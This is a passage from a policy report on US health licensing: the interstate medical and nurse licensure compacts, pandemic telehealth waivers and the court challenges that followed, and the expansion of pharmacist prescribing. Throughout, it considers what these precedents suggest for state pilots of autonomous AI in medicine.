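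A doctor who uses the compact applies once, through a main state of licence, and other member states then issue their own full licences based on that state's checks. The main state is normally one where the doctor lives, does at least a quarter of their work or has an employer. Its board checks the doctor's training, specialty certification, disciplinary history and criminal record, then issues a letter of qualification. The doctor pays $700 to apply, plus each chosen state's licence fee, which ranges from $35 to $895, according to Physicians Thrive, a company that sells financial services to doctors.

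The compact saves time more than money. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against New Jersey's licence rule said that a doctor licensed elsewhere would pay $550 and wait about three months by the state's ordinary route, or pay $700 and wait a matter of weeks through the compact. About half of doctors get their letter within 30 days, according to the *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the IMLCC, the commission that runs the compact. North Carolina became active in the compact in January 2026 and has since issued its compact licences in under ten days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC’s impact on NC* (2026).

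Membership grew steadily and has now reached most of the country:

| Year | Members | Licences issued since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About a dozen states had passed it | None |
| 2017 | About 20 states | First licences in April |
| 2022 | 30 states and the District of Columbia | Not available |
| 2024 | 40 states, the District of Columbia and Guam | 100,000 by April |
| 2025 | 42 states, the District of Columbia and Guam | More than 170,000 |

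Alaska joined the compact in June 2026. Use of the compact has also grown. In IMLCC's *Data Study Year 8* (2025), which covers a selection of completed applications, the number of letters of qualification rose from 3,328 in the year to March 2021 to 7,868 in the year to March 2025. The State of Maine says it now issues about half of its permanent medical licences through the compact.

These figures count licences rather than patients, and a doctor may hold ten licences but rarely use most of them. Each licence also has its own fee and renewal date, and IMLCC's *FY2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists keeping track of them as a main concern for doctors. Shannon MacDonald, a Massachusetts cancer specialist, estimates that getting a licence in every state would cost about $90,000 (Lopez, 2026, *The doctor who helped save her is in another state*).

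Some of the largest states have stayed out of the compact. In April 2025 California, Oregon and Virginia were not taking part, and New York and Massachusetts had only introduced bills, according to a status list from IMLCC (2025). California's board had known about the compact since at least 2014, when it commented on the draft. The compact also changes little in its members' own laws. Its text, *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (IMLCC, 2021), describes it as "another pathway for licensure" that does not otherwise change a state's practice act.

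### Psychologists and Florida went further

The psychologists' compact, PSYPACT, goes further. Like the nurses' compact, it grants a multistate privilege, so one authorisation lets a psychologist treat patients by telehealth in every member state without a second licence. The psychologist must hold a licence in a member state and be there during the session. A separate permit allows up to 30 days a year of in-person work in another member state.

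Arizona was the first state to pass PSYPACT, in 2016. The compact took effect after a seventh state passed it in 2019, began accepting applications in 2020, and had about 40 member states by 2025. Psychologists may have found a shared privilege easier to agree on than doctors did because most psychologists neither prescribe nor perform procedures, so differences between state laws matter less.

In 2019 Florida acted on its own, creating a telehealth registration open to clinicians from any state, whether or not that state admits Florida's clinicians. The registration resembles the special licence in the 1996 model act but covers many professions. Arizona passed its own permanent law in 2021. Florida has since joined the doctors' compact, so a doctor elsewhere can now either register for telehealth in Florida or get a full Florida licence through the compact.

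### The pandemic waivers

In early 2020 all fifty states and the District of Columbia issued emergency orders that let out-of-state clinicians treat their residents by telehealth, on varying terms. According to the plaintiffs who later sued New Jersey, the state let any out-of-state doctor treat existing patients remotely, let them treat new patients only for COVID-19, and offered a free temporary licence within 24 hours. The orders were tied to the emergency, so most lapsed as it ended. By April 2022 only 15 states still had some flexibility.

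The waivers make a useful natural experiment because they ended at different times, so states can be compared. It is harder to measure the effect of introducing them, because they began everywhere at about the same time, just as the pandemic was keeping patients away from clinics.

*Interstate Telehealth Use By Medicare Beneficiaries Before And After COVID-19 Licensure Waivers* (Andino, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) analysed a random 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. From 2017 to 2019, the sample had about 1,600 out-of-state telehealth visits in a typical quarter. That number rose to 171,754 in the second quarter of 2020 and had fallen to just under 100,000 by the end of the year. Out-of-state telehealth made up only 0.8% of all outpatient visits in 2020. Its share of telehealth visits fell from 8% to 5% because telehealth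 within states grew even faster.

Patients used the waivers mainly to see clinicians in neighbouring states, who accounted for 64% of the out-of-state visits studied by Andino and colleagues. States whose residents already travelled most for in-person care also had the highest use of out-of-state telehealth. In Utah, only 2.3% of outpatient visits of any kind crossed the state line.

Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues (2022), in *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits*, studied all traditional Medicare claims and came to similar conclusions. In the first half of 2021, 422,547 patients, or 5% of telehealth users, had at least one out-of-state telehealth visit. Patients living within 15 miles of a state border had 57% of the out-of-state visits. Out-of-state visits made up 38.5% of telehealth visits in the District of Columbia, compared with 1% in California. Nearly all of the District's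 out-of-state visits were with clinicians in Maryland or Virginia. In about 63% of out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person.

Some patients depended on distant specialists. About 10% of telehealth visits for cancer and 13% of those to assess organ transplants crossed a state line. Patients with out-of-state visits were more likely to live in rural areas.

In mental health care, by contrast, the waivers seem to have brought in new patients. *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers with out-of-state tele-mental health care*, which covers 2019 to 2021, reports that out-of-state telehealth's share of visits rose by about 4.6 percentage points among new patients and 0.4 points among established ones. A first therapy appointment needs no physical examination, which makes it easier to start with a therapist far away.

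These studies probably undercount border crossing because they rely on home addresses. *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address* (Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman, 2025) used internet addresses to locate patients of one academic health system. Of about 150,000 primary care visits between May 2020 and September 2021, 19.2% were out of state by internet address, compared with 10.1% by home address. The system is near where three states meet, so its rates are higher than most would be. But the gap matters for the patient-location rule. Clinicians are supposed to confirm where the patient is at each visit, but states rarely enforce this. Software could check a patient's location every time, so a state could reasonably make that a condition of letting an AI service operate.

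The best evidence on what happened when waivers ended comes from *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships* (Bressman, Werner and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used private insurance claims to identify 55,845 pairs of patients and out-of-state clinicians who had met at least twice, including at least once by telehealth, while every state had a waiver. They then compared three states whose waivers expired in mid-2021 (Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin) with five that kept theirs for at least another year (California, Georgia, Indiana, New Hampshire and New York).

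Where the waiver had expired, the odds that a patient saw the same clinician in the following year were 24% lower. They were 35% lower for patients more than 200 miles away, and also for those who had already had four or more visits. This difference did not appear when the clinician was licensed in the patient's state, which supports licensing as the cause. It also did not appear in mental health care, perhaps partly because psychologists in Colorado could already use PSYPACT.

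Unexpectedly, the odds of an in-person visit fell by 27%, but those of a telehealth visit fell by only 10%. Patients had always been free to travel to the doctor's own state, so a licence rule should have reduced telehealth visits more. Bressman and colleagues suggest that many clinicians did not know the rules had changed and carried on by video, while other patients stopped seeing the doctor altogether. Differences between the two groups of states might also explain some of the result, since the study included only eight states.

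*Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* describes other patients who complied by driving just over the border into their doctor's state and parking there for a video appointment. This made the visit legal, although they saw the same doctor on a screen as before.

### The lawsuits over the licence rule

Doctors and patients have challenged the patient-location rule in court, so far without success. The most important decision is *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. MacDonald treated a boy for a rare cancer when he was 18 months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey, and his family wants to consult her by video if his annual scans show anything unusual. She, a Pittsburgh surgeon and several patients sued.

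Their strongest argument was about free speech, since the doctors wanted only to talk to patients. On 31 August 2026 the court agreed that medical advice is speech and that New Jersey's law restricts it by content. Courts usually strike down such laws, but the judges applied a less demanding test because of the history of medical licensing, which goes back to a royal charter of 1518 in England and had reached every American state by 1898. New Jersey's law met that test because the extra burden of some forms, a few weeks and several hundred dollars was "slight". The claim that the law unfairly obstructed trade between states failed for similar reasons.

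The doctors wanted recognition, meaning that New Jersey would accept their home-state licences for advice, but the court declined to require this. The compact counted against them, because a state that offers a quick route to a licence can more easily argue that requiring one does little harm.

A similar suit, *Sean McBride et al. v. Hawkins (2024)*, challenges California's rule. A district judge dismissed part of it in November 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The court heard the appeal on 13 April 2026 (Clough 2026, *'Gay Conversion' Ruling Nixes Telehealth Ban, 9th Circ. Told*) and appears not to have ruled yet. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Can California silence a doctor-patient phone call?* that the rule protects California doctors from competition more than it protects patients. If the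 Ninth Circuit agrees, the two appeals courts will be in conflict, and the U.S. Supreme Court may have to settle it. Neither case involves software. A company whose AI only gives advice might try the same free-speech argument, but the argument would be weaker for a company whose AI issues prescriptions.

### What this suggests for AI pilots

Utah's agreement with Doctronic has an end date, as the pandemic waivers did. Almost every state had a waiver and patients used it, but most legislatures let it lapse. Lopez reports that about 30 states now tightly limit interstate telehealth. Utah's AI pilots will probably lapse too unless its legislature acts.

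A good safety record may not be enough to prevent that. The plaintiffs in New Jersey alleged that nobody was harmed during the two years of looser rules, but this did not help them. In 2026 California's Senate passed a narrow bill to let cancer patients in remission keep seeing their out-of-state specialists by video, but it died in the Assembly. The medical board and the state medical association objected mainly that out-of-state doctors might not know California's standards and would be hard to discipline. The committee chair who voted against it said that patients would have no recourse after malpractice. Opponents of autonomous AI can make the same objections, and data on how often doctors agree with the software would not answer them. Utah's draft law would at least address recourse by letting patients sue whoever controls the software.

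AI pilots have one advantage over the waivers. The patients who benefited from the waivers were scattered and mostly unorganised, but the company behind an AI pilot will lose its business if the permission ends. Teladoc was in that position in Texas and kept up the pressure for more than two years until the law changed.

States should also plan for what happens to patients if a pilot ends. Many patients who lost an out-of-state doctor in 2021 seem not to have replaced that care with in-person visits. Someone who relies on software to renew a blood-pressure prescription could be left without the drug, and many Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. A pilot agreement could require the company to arrange a final renewal and an appointment with a human prescriber before the pilot ends.

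## Why did the nurse compact spread, and which states stayed out?

Since 1999, 43 states and territories have passed the Nurse Licensure Compact, which lets registered nurses work across member states without the separate state licences that doctors still need. It also covers licensed practical nurses, who have shorter training.

The compact's growth slowed after the first two years and picked up again only once it adopted a stricter entry standard. California, New York and Illinois still have not joined, and very few states have joined a similar compact for more highly trained nurses.

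### One nurse, two states

Suppose a nurse lives in Utah and advises patients in Texas by phone. Both states are members of the compact. Utah issues his licence because he lives there, regardless of where his employer is. If he worked in Utah but lived in Nevada, which is not a member, he could get just an ordinary licence, valid only in Utah.

Utah must check that a nurse meets eleven requirements before giving him a multistate licence. Besides the usual training, examination and criminal record check, he needs a licence free of restrictions and no disqualifying misdemeanour related to nursing. He also can't be in a monitoring programme, which some boards offer as an alternative to discipline. The full list is in the Alaska Legislature's *House Bill No. 351* (2026), which would bring Alaska into the compact. A nurse who does not meet one of these requirements can still apply for a single-state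 licence, so joining the compact does not require a state to change whom it lets practise at home.

If a Texas patient complains about a nurse licensed in Utah, the Texas board can investigate, subpoena witnesses in Utah and withdraw the nurse's privilege to practise in Texas, but only Utah can act on the licence. Texas reports its action to a shared database, whose administrator alerts Utah. Utah must take the conduct as seriously as if it had happened in Utah, but it applies its own law in deciding what to do.

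If Utah suspends the licence, the nurse loses the right to practise in every other member state until Utah lifts the restriction. If only Texas acts, he can keep practising elsewhere. The doctors' compact is stricter, since any member's suspension spreads to the others.

A nurse can hold only one multistate licence at a time. A nurse with a Utah multistate licence who moves to Texas has 60 days to apply for a Texas licence, according to Nurseslabs' *Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) 2026*, and the Utah licence then lapses. If the nurse moves instead to California, which is outside the compact, the Utah licence becomes a single-state licence, and the nurse needs a California licence to work there.

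### Half the country, then a pause

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) endorsed mutual recognition in 1997 and released the compact in 1999. Maryland's *Nurse Licensure Compact* page claims that Maryland was the first state to join, but *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (DePasquale and Stange, 2016) says that Utah and Arkansas passed the compact first. Fourteen states had joined by the end of 2001, but the next 11 took another 14 years.

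| Date | Members | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4 | Maryland, Texas, Utah and Wisconsin put the compact into effect |
| 2001 | 14 | The early rush ended |
| 2015 | 25 | NCSBN approved a redesign |
| January 2018 | 29 | The redesigned compact replaced the old one |
| 2019 | 34 | New states were joining again |
| 2023 | 39 | Washington State passed it |
| November 2024 | 42 | Massachusetts passed it |
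| 2026 | 43 | 40 had fully implemented it |

The usual explanation for the plateau is criminal background checks, according to *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings. Under the first compact, a nurse in good standing who lived in a member state got multistate rights automatically. A state that fingerprinted its own nurses could therefore have to accept nurses from a state that didn't.

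The redesign wrote the eleven requirements into the compact itself. It also forced existing members to choose between passing the new version and sharing licences with a shrinking group. The new version would start once 26 states had passed it, or at the end of 2018 if that came sooner, and any state that passed it would then leave the old compact within six months.

Ten states passed the new version in 2016 and 16 more in 2017, according to slides on the New Mexico Legislature's website. It took legal effect on 20 July 2017, when the twenty-sixth state passed it, and began operating on 19 January 2018. By then NCSBN counted 29 members. Of the first 26 states, 21 were old members passing the new text, according to American Nurse's *Enhanced Nurse Licensure Compact*, so only about five were new. Most of the growth in membership came later and more slowly.

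Nobody seems to have tested whether the background checks caused that growth. The pandemic also helped. Every state had let in nurses from elsewhere, and several legislatures then considered making that permanent. Membership becomes more valuable as more states join. A Utah nurse could use the compact in only three other states in 2000 and can now use it in about 40. The redesign probably won over states that liked the idea but distrusted other states' checks. It did little for states that objected over money or labour, and many of those still have not joined.

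Each old member's legislature had to pass the new compact to join it. The compact's text therefore supports the Alaska Board of Nursing's *Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC) Information* page, which says that old members were not grandfathered in, over Brookings, which says that they were. Nurses who already had a multistate licence, however, could keep renewing it even if they would have failed the new tests, unless they moved to another state or later did something disqualifying. The board therefore goes too far when it says that every nurse with a multistate licence has met the same standard. A compact for AI would need to settle whether software that a state had approved under an older, looser test could keep its permission.

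### The case for staying out

Nurseslabs lists California, New York, Illinois, Oregon, Nevada, Minnesota, Alaska and Hawaii among the states that have not joined. Nurses' unions, licence fees and control over standards come up repeatedly in those states' debates about joining.

Unions worry most about bargaining power. In a state with high wages, the wait for a licence limits how fast hospitals can bring in nurses from elsewhere. Without that wait, a hospital could replace strikers more quickly, and an inflow of travelling nurses might pull wages down. Unions in New York also argue that the compact does not address the causes of the nursing shortage, such as pay and working conditions, according to the general article *Nurse Licensure Compact*. New York's governor proposed joining in two successive budgets, and the legislature rejected the proposal both times. Oregon gave up an attempt to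 join in 2016 after its nurses' association objected.

Not all union members oppose the compact. When the Alaska Board of Nursing surveyed the state's nurses, 92% of those who replied wanted Alaska to join, as did 85% of the union members among them. But only 22% of nurses replied, and the board was campaigning for the compact, so true support could be much lower.

The best evidence on fees comes from Hawaii, whose legislature asked for a study before deciding whether to join. The Hawaii State Center for Nursing's *Feasibility and Impact of the State Adopting the Nurse Licensure Compact* (2023) reports that more than 33,000 nurses hold a Hawaii licence but only 57% of them live there. About half of the others already have a multistate licence, so if Hawaii joined, roughly 7,000 nurses, or one in five, could stop paying for a Hawaii licence.

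The state would lose that money but still have to do much of the work. It would have to investigate complaints about visiting nurses and pay the expenses of witnesses it summoned from other states. It could try to recover the cost from the nurse, but might not succeed. Other states have raised the price of a multistate licence for their own residents to make up for the lost income. The centre that ran the study gets part of its income from licence fees, so it had a financial interest in the result, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

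Hovde (2023) works for the Washington Policy Center, which campaigned for Washington State to join, and argues in *Joining 37 other states in the Nurse Licensure Compact* that money and control come before patients in decisions about the compact. The Alaska board expects nurses' fees to fall if Alaska joins, because its staff would no longer repeat checks that another state has done.

Hawaii would lose some control partly because its board would know less about visiting nurses. The board now has a file on every nurse who may work in the state. Under the compact, visiting nurses wouldn't apply to the board, so it would have only the shared database, which the study describes as much thinner than the board's own files. Guam, Louisiana, Washington State and Rhode Island ask for some form of registration for visiting nurses, usually by their employers, but the Hawaii group doubted that such rules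 could be enforced. Hawaii also requires nurses to complete 30 hours of continuing education or an equivalent, while visitors would follow their home state's rules. Members must also accept rules made by the compact's commission, on which each member has one vote.

Supporters can answer that the state where the patient is still applies its own practice law and can bar a visiting nurse from practicing there. They can also point to the nurse shortage. A 2023 analysis found that 22% of registered nurse jobs in Alaska's hospitals were vacant and that filling one took 118 days on average.

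The Hawaii group could not say whether the compact would fix the shortage there, and it did not recommend for or against joining. It found that a state can speed up licensing by itself. Hawaii took an average of 57 working days to process an application in the first five months of 2023 and 24 days that summer, after hiring relief staff. Before the pandemic, the state also gave applicants temporary permits within about three days. A state that can do this gets some of the benefit of the compact without giving anything up.

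These objections would probably be stronger for AI. A board that lost 7,000 nurses' fees would at least be dealing with individual nurses. If one state's approval let software practise everywhere, a board could get complaints about the treatment of thousands of its residents without having received any fees from the company or seen its test results.

### Alaska's offer to the unions

Alaska's governor first proposed joining the compact in 2020, but the legislature has not yet agreed. The latest version, Alaska Legislature's *SB 124* (2025), went to a Senate committee in March 2025. On 11 February 2026, the state House voted against adding the compact to another bill, as the Alaska Legislature's *House Journal Supplement* (2026) records.

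Twelve days later Representative Fields introduced HB 351, which offers the compact together with protections for nurses already in Alaska:

- Once nurses give notice of a strike, and until it ends, a health facility could hire only nurses with an Alaska licence or visiting nurses who already had a job in the state.
- Every hospital would need a staffing committee to set minimum ratios of nurses to patients, and at least half its members would be nurses who are not managers.
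- Employers would report each visiting nurse to the board, and health facilities would pay about half the cost of regulating nurses who practise under the compact.
- The whole arrangement, including Alaska's membership, would end on 1 July 2032 unless the legislature renewed it.

Alaska can't change the compact because every member has to pass substantially the same text, so Alaska's conditions apply to employers in the state and barely affect visiting nurses. A nurse could still practise if their employer failed to report them. Similarly, an Illinois bill from the 2023–2024 session would have joined the compact while stating that state labour law still applied and refusing to share the contents of nurses' criminal records, according to LegiScan's *IL HB4988*.

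HB 351 had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to *HB 351* (2026) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Supporters will have to start again with a new legislature in 2027. Massachusetts, another long-standing holdout, passed the compact in November 2024 as part of a large economic development bill, according to the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association's *Massachusetts Hospitals, Nursing Leaders Celebrate Passage of Nurse Licensure Compact* (2024). Connecticut had joined shortly before.

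### Did nurses move?

DePasquale and Stange found little sign that the compact sent nurses where patients needed them, which its supporters had expected it to do. They used census surveys from 1990 to 2012 covering more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers. States joined at different times, so the researchers could compare how nurses' work changed in states that joined and in states that didn't. They then subtracted the change among health workers the compact did not cover, such as doctors and medical assistants, so that a local boom in health care jobs would not look like an effect of the compact.

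Joining the compact had no clear effect on whether nurses worked or how many hours they worked. The change in the share of nurses in the labour force was between a fall of 0.6 percentage points and a rise of 0.6. For employment it was between a fall of 0.8 points and a rise of 0.8, and for weekly hours between a fall of 0.2 hours and a rise of one hour. Hospitals' own staffing figures for 1995 to 2009 showed no clear change either.

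DePasquale and Stange also looked at 189 counties on state borders, where the compact should matter most. Nurses there were about twice as likely to commute to another state if both states belonged to the compact. But other health workers there also commuted more, so the compact was probably not the reason. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the compact changed a nurse's chance of working in another member state by between −1.6 and +0.2 percentage points. In some narrower comparisons, nurses worked one or two hours more a week, but most results were close to zero.

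Their explanation is that the barrier was already low. A second licence cost a nurse about $250 and took six weeks at most, which is little compared with moving house. They could not measure telephone nursing or nurses working in several states at once, so they may have missed part of the benefit.

Some later researchers disagree. Brookings cites a study by Shakya, Ghosh and Norris, who estimated that nurses in the compact were 11% more likely to move to other compact states and work there. Research that the Hawaii group reviewed found that military spouses, who often have to move, were 8–25% more likely to have a job.

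These results conflict less than they seem to, because few nurses move to another state in any year. If three in a hundred moved without the compact, an 11% increase would raise that to about 3.3. DePasquale and Stange warned that moves were too rare for them to detect small effects. The compact probably helps a minority of mobile nurses and adds little to the total supply. Telehealth hardly changed either, at least before the pandemic. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Nurse Licensure Compact's Effect on Telemedicine Usage* (2023) found slightly more out-of-state telemedicine in compact states in 2019 insurance claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

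States kept joining the compact without good evidence that it produced more nurses. Hospitals wanted faster hiring, and military families wanted to avoid relicensing. Trial results may likewise not decide how fast autonomous AI spreads.

The nurse compact's small effects are a poor guide to what would happen if states shared permission for AI. A nurse can work only so many hours, even with a license that covers many states, but a company could offer the same software in every member state on the first day. One state's mistake in permitting it would therefore affect far more people.

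### The compact that stalled

The nurse compact doesn't cover advanced practice nurses, who are registered nurses with graduate training. They include nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. According to Thentia's *A brief history of the Nurse Licensure Compact*, NCSBN developed a separate compact for them. The current version, from 2020, can take effect only after seven states pass it, and only a handful have.

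The main obstacle is that some states let nurse practitioners practise independently, while others require a formal agreement with a doctor. Registered nurses don't raise this problem, because states broadly agree on what they do.

The 2020 version of the compact overrides state rules that require nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a doctor, so states with such rules have good reason to stay out. If Texas joined, a nurse practitioner from Arizona, which allows independent practice, could treat Texas patients without the agreement that Texas requires of its own nurse practitioners. They would soon ask for the same freedom, and Texas doctors would object. If the compact instead left the matter to the patient's state, the Arizona nurse practitioner would have to find a Texas doctor to sign an agreement before she saw any patients there, and the shared licence would save her little.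 The 2020 version also requires roughly a year of full-time practice first, which lost it the support of some nurse practitioners.

States are having the same argument about AI. Utah has a contract with Doctronic, while Illinois limits AI therapy. If a compact between the two states kept the Illinois rule for Illinois patients, a company approved in Utah would need a clinician for each of those patients. If the compact set the rule aside, Illinois would refuse to join. A compact for autonomous AI is therefore unlikely to attract more than a few like-minded states until most states agree on which tasks software may do alone. Better testing standards would not be enough, just as stricter background checks did not bring in states that objected to the nurse compact for other reasons.

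A compact for supervised AI would be easier to agree on, since states that insist on a doctor's approval would give up nothing. But it would be of little use, because the doctor who reviews each case already needs permission to practise in the patient's state, and software supervised this way generally needs no licence of its own.

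## How did pharmacists gain the power to prescribe?

Pharmacists can now prescribe at least a few drugs in every state, according to *Let Pharmacists Prescribe* (Joffe and Singer, 2024), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute. They are the closest precedent for software that prescribes because states gave them a power that their licence had not included, whereas telehealth and the nurse compact only let clinicians do the same work in more places.

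Pharmacists have been gaining the power to prescribe for more than 40 years, and the change is far from complete. In some states they still need a doctor's written agreement to prescribe most drugs, while in Idaho they can treat many minor conditions alone.

### Four ways to let a pharmacist prescribe

Suppose a woman goes to a pharmacy with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Whether the pharmacist can prescribe an antibiotic depends on the form of authority the state has chosen.

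The most restrictive form is a collaborative practice agreement, in which a doctor or another prescriber sets out what the pharmacist may start or change. The pharmacist could treat the woman only after finding a doctor to sign an agreement that covers infections. Some agreements apply only to patients the doctor has referred, and others to anyone who fits a description. Adams (2020), who worked for Idaho's pharmacy board, reports in *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* that 49 states allowed such agreements by 2020.

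Under a statewide protocol, pharmacists do not need to find a doctor. A state agency publishes instructions for treating a condition, and any qualified pharmacist may use them but must follow them exactly. The agency has to revise the instructions whenever medical guidelines change. For example, NACDS (2026), the association of chain pharmacies, reported that Oregon's pharmacy board held a special meeting in September 2026 to adopt new vaccine protocols. Some states instead use a standing order, which a doctor at a state agency signs on behalf of everyone. If that doctor leaves, the state needs a new order.

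A state can also list the drugs or conditions that pharmacists may handle without a doctor. If urinary infections were on the list, the pharmacist could treat the woman and choose the drug.

The loosest form is a standard-of-care rule, which does not list what pharmacists may do. Under the Idaho Code, pharmacists must decide for themselves whether any law expressly prohibits an act, whether it is consistent with their own education, training and experience, and whether a reasonable and prudent person with similar training would do it in a similar setting. The board can discipline a pharmacist who falls below that standard. The state therefore mostly judges care afterwards, rather than defining good care in advance as it does with a protocol. Doctors and nurses work under much the same rule.

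A legislature can adopt a standard-of-care rule and still limit pharmacists' power to prescribe. The American Pharmacists Association's *Iowa bill updates pharmacy practice act to standard of care framework* (2024) lists Alaska among the states that have moved to this model. But pharmacists in Alaska still can't prescribe contraceptives, and in May the Alaska Board of Pharmacy (2026) listed two bills on pharmacist prescribing as unfinished business.

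### Washington's agreements and Florida's list

Washington State has allowed agreements since 1979 and does not restrict the patients, diseases or drugs they can cover, according to *Expanding Access to Patient Care in Community Pharmacies for Minor Illnesses* (Akers, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The state's pharmacy association, WSPA (2024), reports that pharmacists had filed 33,000 of them with the state by 2018. Agreements have worked best in hospitals and clinics, where pharmacists and doctors already work together. Adams found that they were less common in high-street pharmacies, partly because local doctors may see pharmacists who treat patients as competitors for their business.

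In 1985, Florida tried letting pharmacists order some drugs without a doctor's signature. Under the Florida Statutes' *Pharmacist's order for medicinal drugs; dispensing procedure; development of formulary* (2023), a committee of three doctors, three pharmacists and a seventh member they choose draws up a list of drugs that pharmacists can order. The list can include antihistamines, fluoride and some creams for infections. Pharmacists may not refill these orders.

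Few Florida pharmacists used their power to prescribe. The first list of drugs they could prescribe included lice shampoo and slightly stronger versions of cold and headache remedies. Pharmacists told the Associated Press that patients could get the same effect by taking more of an ordinary remedy. Surveys at the time suggested that between a sixth and a third of pharmacists were prescribing or planned to, according to Joffe and Singer. Florida last updated the list in 2007, and in 2020 it passed a broader law that lets pharmacists treat illnesses such as flu.

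Pharmacists' use of the list was not very reassuring either. About 18 months after the law took effect, Eng, Bulfer and colleagues (1991), in *Assessment of the Florida Pharmacist Self-care Consultant Law*, sent trained shoppers with made-up complaints to 21 pharmacies. The pharmacists followed the rules on labels and quantities very well, but they did very poorly at asking about general health and other medicines. Nobody was checking these conversations, whereas an inspector can check a label.

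### Vaccines, then contraceptives

States began letting pharmacists give vaccines in the 1990s, and now all of them do. By 2020, pharmacies were giving about a third of flu vaccines, according to Adams. This power was relatively easy to grant because the patient is usually well and the pharmacist does not have to diagnose anything.

States still differ in how much freedom they give pharmacists to vaccinate. In New York, pharmacists need an agreement with a doctor and may give adults only the vaccines named in the law (Jennifer Adams, *Empowering Pharmacy Personnel*, 2026). California moved vaccines for anyone aged three or over to a standard-of-care rule in January 2026 (NACDS, 2025).

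Pharmacists next gained the power to prescribe contraception. Federal rules made nearly all hormonal contraceptives prescription-only, but a state could decide that a pharmacist counted as a prescriber. Oregon and California began allowing this in 2016, and other states followed steadily. The state counts come from a tracker by the health policy research group KFF, *Pharmacist Prescribing of Hormonal Contraception* (2026), and leave out states that require an agreement with a doctor.

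| End of year | States where pharmacists could prescribe contraceptives without an agreement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2019 | 9 |
| 2021 | 14 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| 2025 | 27 |

Three more states and the District of Columbia had approved the change by February 2026 but not yet put it into effect. Another six allow it only under an agreement, bringing the total to 36 states and the District. Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Ohio are among the 14 that don't allow it. Only nine of the 36 states give pharmacists direct authority to prescribe, and most of the others use protocols or standing orders.

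Other permissions have spread unevenly. Joffe and Singer (2024) found that every state let pharmacists supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Twenty-six let them prescribe drugs that prevent HIV infection, and 21 let them prescribe medicines for stopping smoking, though most of these required an agreement. A map by APhA (2024) shows that 14 of 51 jurisdictions let pharmacists test for and treat at least one of a few infections, such as flu or strep throat, without a doctor's involvement. States have been slower to let pharmacists diagnose an illness than to let them supply a drug whose purpose is already clear.

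### Idaho drops the list

Idaho moved from agreements to a list of drugs and then to a standard-of-care approach in about 20 years, without using a statewide protocol. Its pharmacists could prescribe under agreements by 1998. In 2011 the legislature let them prescribe fluoride supplements, and vaccines for people aged 12 or over, without an agreement. The 2009 flu pandemic had just shown how useful pharmacies could be in an emergency. Naloxone followed in 2015, during the opioid epidemic, and adrenaline injectors for severe allergies in 2016.

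Much of the pressure came from outside the profession. According to Adams, a legislator proposed the naloxone bill, a food allergy group proposed the adrenaline bill, and a dentist championed fluoride. A bill is harder to dismiss as pharmacists looking for business when a patients' group is asking for it.

In early 2017, legislators hearing a bill on medicines for stopping smoking questioned why they had to pass a separate bill for each type of drug. They soon gave the pharmacy board power to add drugs itself, as long as one of four conditions applied:

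- The patient does not need a new diagnosis.
- The condition is minor and usually clears up without treatment.
- A simple test that federal laboratory rules exempt from most requirements can guide the diagnosis.
- The patient's health or safety is at risk without an immediate prescription.

The board's first rules took effect in July 2018 and covered more than 20 categories of drugs and devices. In 2019 the legislature passed a bill that removed the need for the board to list each one. The vote was unanimous, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that supports the reform. Pharmacists could then prescribe any drug that met one of the conditions, except controlled drugs, biological products and drugs that a pharmacy mixes itself.

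Idaho also gave pharmacists duties that other prescribers did not have. They must use a written assessment protocol based on current guidelines and tell the patient's regular doctor what they did. But the board chose not to require a residency or an extra certificate, because such requirements had discouraged pharmacists in other states.

Colorado passed a similar law in 2021, and Montana did so in 2023 despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Iowa adopted a standard-of-care rule for pharmacists in April 2024. California is moving only certain services to that model, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Standard of Care Practice Model* (2025). Hospital pharmacists in Oregon hope to get a bill passed in 2027, and Millard's *Transition Pharmacy to Standard of Care Regulation* describes their plan. The *Model Pharmacist Practice Act* (2026), a template from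 the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), now includes prescribing in its definition of pharmacy practice.

### The doctors' case against it

Unlike Idaho, Washington has so far failed to expand pharmacist prescribing. In June 2024, after 45 years of prescribing under agreements, its pharmacists asked the state to let them prescribe independently (*Applicant Report for Expanded Prescribing by Pharmacists*, 2024). The state formally reviewed the request, and legislators introduced a bill based on the review's recommendations. A Senate committee narrowed the bill from a general standard-of-care rule to a list of conditions, but it still died when the session ended in March 2026 (NACDS, 2026).

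Doctors mostly worried that pharmacists would miss something serious. One emergency doctor asked the Washington State Department of Health (2025) whether pharmacists learn which dog bites need stitches. In Idaho, a physician asked how a pharmacist could tell an ordinary sore throat from cancer. The usual reply is that protocols tell pharmacists which symptoms require a referral, and Adams cites several studies in which pharmacists made these referrals successfully. This is a good answer for urinary infections, which have clear warning signs, but it is less convincing for rare diseases that look like common ones, because a small study would probably include no such cases.

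Doctors also say that care becomes fragmented when patients use several providers. Idaho partly addresses this by requiring pharmacists to notify the patient's regular doctor, but about a quarter of people who go to a pharmacy with a minor illness don't have one. Akers and colleagues concede that even when a patient has a regular doctor, the pharmacist's fax may never reach the patient's record.

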